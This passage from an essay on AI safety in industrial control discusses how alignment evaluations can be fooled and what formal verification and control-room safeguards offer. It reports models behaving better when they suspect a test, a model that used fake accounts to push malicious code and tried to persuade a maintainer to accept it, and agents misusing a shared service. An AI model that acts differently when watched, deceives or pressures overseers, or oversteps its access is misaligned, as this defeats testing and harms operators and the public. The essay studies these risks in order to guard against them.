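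The second bias affects the most encouraging result in the table, the fall from 60 per cent for Mythos 5 to almost nothing in later Claude models. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, although when asked about the purpose of the run, it identified a test 45 per cent of the time. The later models suspected a test much more often, so AISI can't tell whether they behave better or only recognise the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause, which suggests that Anthropic credits improved training more than AISI does.

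Running the test more often would not settle this. Suppose a model attacks in 10 per cent of cases when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 95 per cent of test runs, the measured rate will be 0.5 per cent, however many runs there are. In real use, where it rarely suspects a test, the rate will be close to 10 per cent.

Making tests look more like real use helps, at least for a while. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built scenarios that the models of the time could not reliably distinguish from real use. But testers have to check again whether each new model can tell the difference. Until a test passes that check, they should give bad behaviour more weight than good behaviour.

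Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when the model's output describes the situation as a simulation, because models also produce such output when the situation is real. They cite OpenAI's measurement that this happened in 0.76 per cent of real internal work. A control-room agent that mistook a real upset for a drill could do a great deal of damage.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

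Some researchers think the solution is to stop relying on tests. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that a safety-critical AI system should come with a proof. Their framework has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, and the world model can include its own uncertainty.

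The tank's barrier certificate already has this structure. Its world model is one equation, its specification is a range of levels, and its verifier checks a single step. The proposal would extend this structure to systems whose actions affect people, markets and living things.

Critics object mainly to the first two parts. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs about the physical world can at best cover rough approximations over short periods, and that progress in AI is unlikely to change this soon. Supporters can reply that a rough model is still useful if its error bounds are accurate. The tank's proof, for example, tolerates several litres per second of combined error. But the tank's engineers can compare that margin with plant records, whereas nobody has comparable records of how strangers respond to everything an AI agent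 might write to them.

In 2026, AI systems became far better at writing proofs that a computer can check. Two properties might have prevented the AISI incident. The first, that no data leaves the test network except to listed addresses, concerns software, and engineers can state it exactly. The second is that the agent harms nobody outside the exercise. To prove that, the world model would have to represent which accounts belong to real people and what would harm them. A faster prover doesn't supply those facts, and it can prove the wrong statement just as easily, such as CERN's printed formula with its missing "not".

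The gains therefore leave the main obstacle in place, but they could make containment much stronger. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof of seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code, after roughly 20 person-years of proof work. Few companies would put that much work into verifying the many programs around an AI agent. If AI does most of the proving, a developer could reasonably verify the network filters, the permission system and shared services like the one that OpenAI's agents misused. Such proofs still depend on their assumptions. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, extracted secrets through the timing of processor operations, which seL4's original proof did not cover.

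The more promising use of the proposal is to have the general model design a small controller for the tank and write a proof that the controller keeps the level within limits. This requires no proof about the general model itself. Engineers check the property and the plant equation, a separate program checks the proof, and only the small controller goes into service. A valid proof holds even if the general model is unreliable or trying to deceive the engineers. They would still have to watch for a property that sounds right but leaves out something important.

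### General models in the control room

Process plants have begun using general or semi-general models in operations. In June 2026, Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition after a live trial at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi (Honeywell, 2026). The system works within Honeywell's distributed control system and uses what the company calls autonomous agents to deal with abnormal situations. Indian Chemical News reports that it can recommend corrective actions and in some cases carry them out.

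In several pilots, the system predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead. On the example tank with 5 litres per second of excess inflow, an operator has 2 minutes between the alarm and the interlock, and such a warning would give them 7 to 12. But the average warning time doesn't show how many incidents the system missed or how many warnings were false. Once agents act on the predictions, these errors become harder to count, because nobody can tell whether an alarm that never sounded would have sounded without their intervention. The plant should therefore measure both error rates in advisory mode first.

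An auditor needs to know what kind of model the agents use, which actions they may take without approval, and which safeguards they cannot affect, but Honeywell's announcement includes none of this. The plant's interlocks presumably remain, and the IEC 61511 limit on how much risk reduction can be claimed for ordinary control also applies to the agents. Honeywell also expects the product to widen each operator's responsibilities and help less experienced staff run plants as veterans do. If Bainbridge is right that skills fade without use, these operators are the least able to take over when the agents fail, so the risk analysis should claim less risk reduction from them.

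SUPCON, a Chinese supplier of control systems, has built a Time-series Pre-trained Transformer (TPT) that learns from sensor data instead of text. Several of the problems above are milder for such a model in a refinery. Its outputs are numbers with units, so software can restrict a proposed furnace temperature to a fixed range, and engineers can check a prediction against a heat balance. There is also little reason to expect it to recognise when it is being tested. Failure rates remain a problem, because one supplier's update can change the model at many sites at once. The refinery's auditor most needs to know whether the model writes setpoints to the DCS or only displays them to an operator.

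Experiments with language models as controllers have mostly been small. In *Pre-Trained Large Language Models for Industrial Control* (2023), Song and colleagues had GPT-4 run the heating and cooling of simulated buildings, and it did about as well as reinforcement learning while using far less data. In *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (2024), Vyas and Mercangöz controlled the temperature of a small device on a microcontroller. One agent proposed an action, another checked it, and a third sent rejected proposals back with new instructions. The check catches careless errors, but agents built on the same language model may agree on a wrong answer, so the checker should not count as an independent protection layer.

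The guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 is stricter than these experiments. Besides advising against language models for safety decisions, it recommends that plants keep people responsible for the process and make sure the process can continue if an AI system fails. It also favours sending data out to an AI system over giving the system a standing connection into the control network. This restores a physical limit, because an agent with no connection into that network can't move the valves.

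On the example tank, a plant could let a language-model agent propose a setpoint between 1.7 and 2.1 metres. Ordinary software would reject anything else, the PID controller would hold the level, and the interlock would still have its own sensor. Even at the highest permitted setpoint, the level would have to rise another 70 centimetres to trigger the interlock. The agent's messages are harder to restrict, and it could still persuade an operator to widen the range or bypass the interlock, much as Mythos 5 tried to persuade a maintainer to accept its code. Any such request should go through management of change, with approval from an engineer who has checked the plant data without the agent's help.
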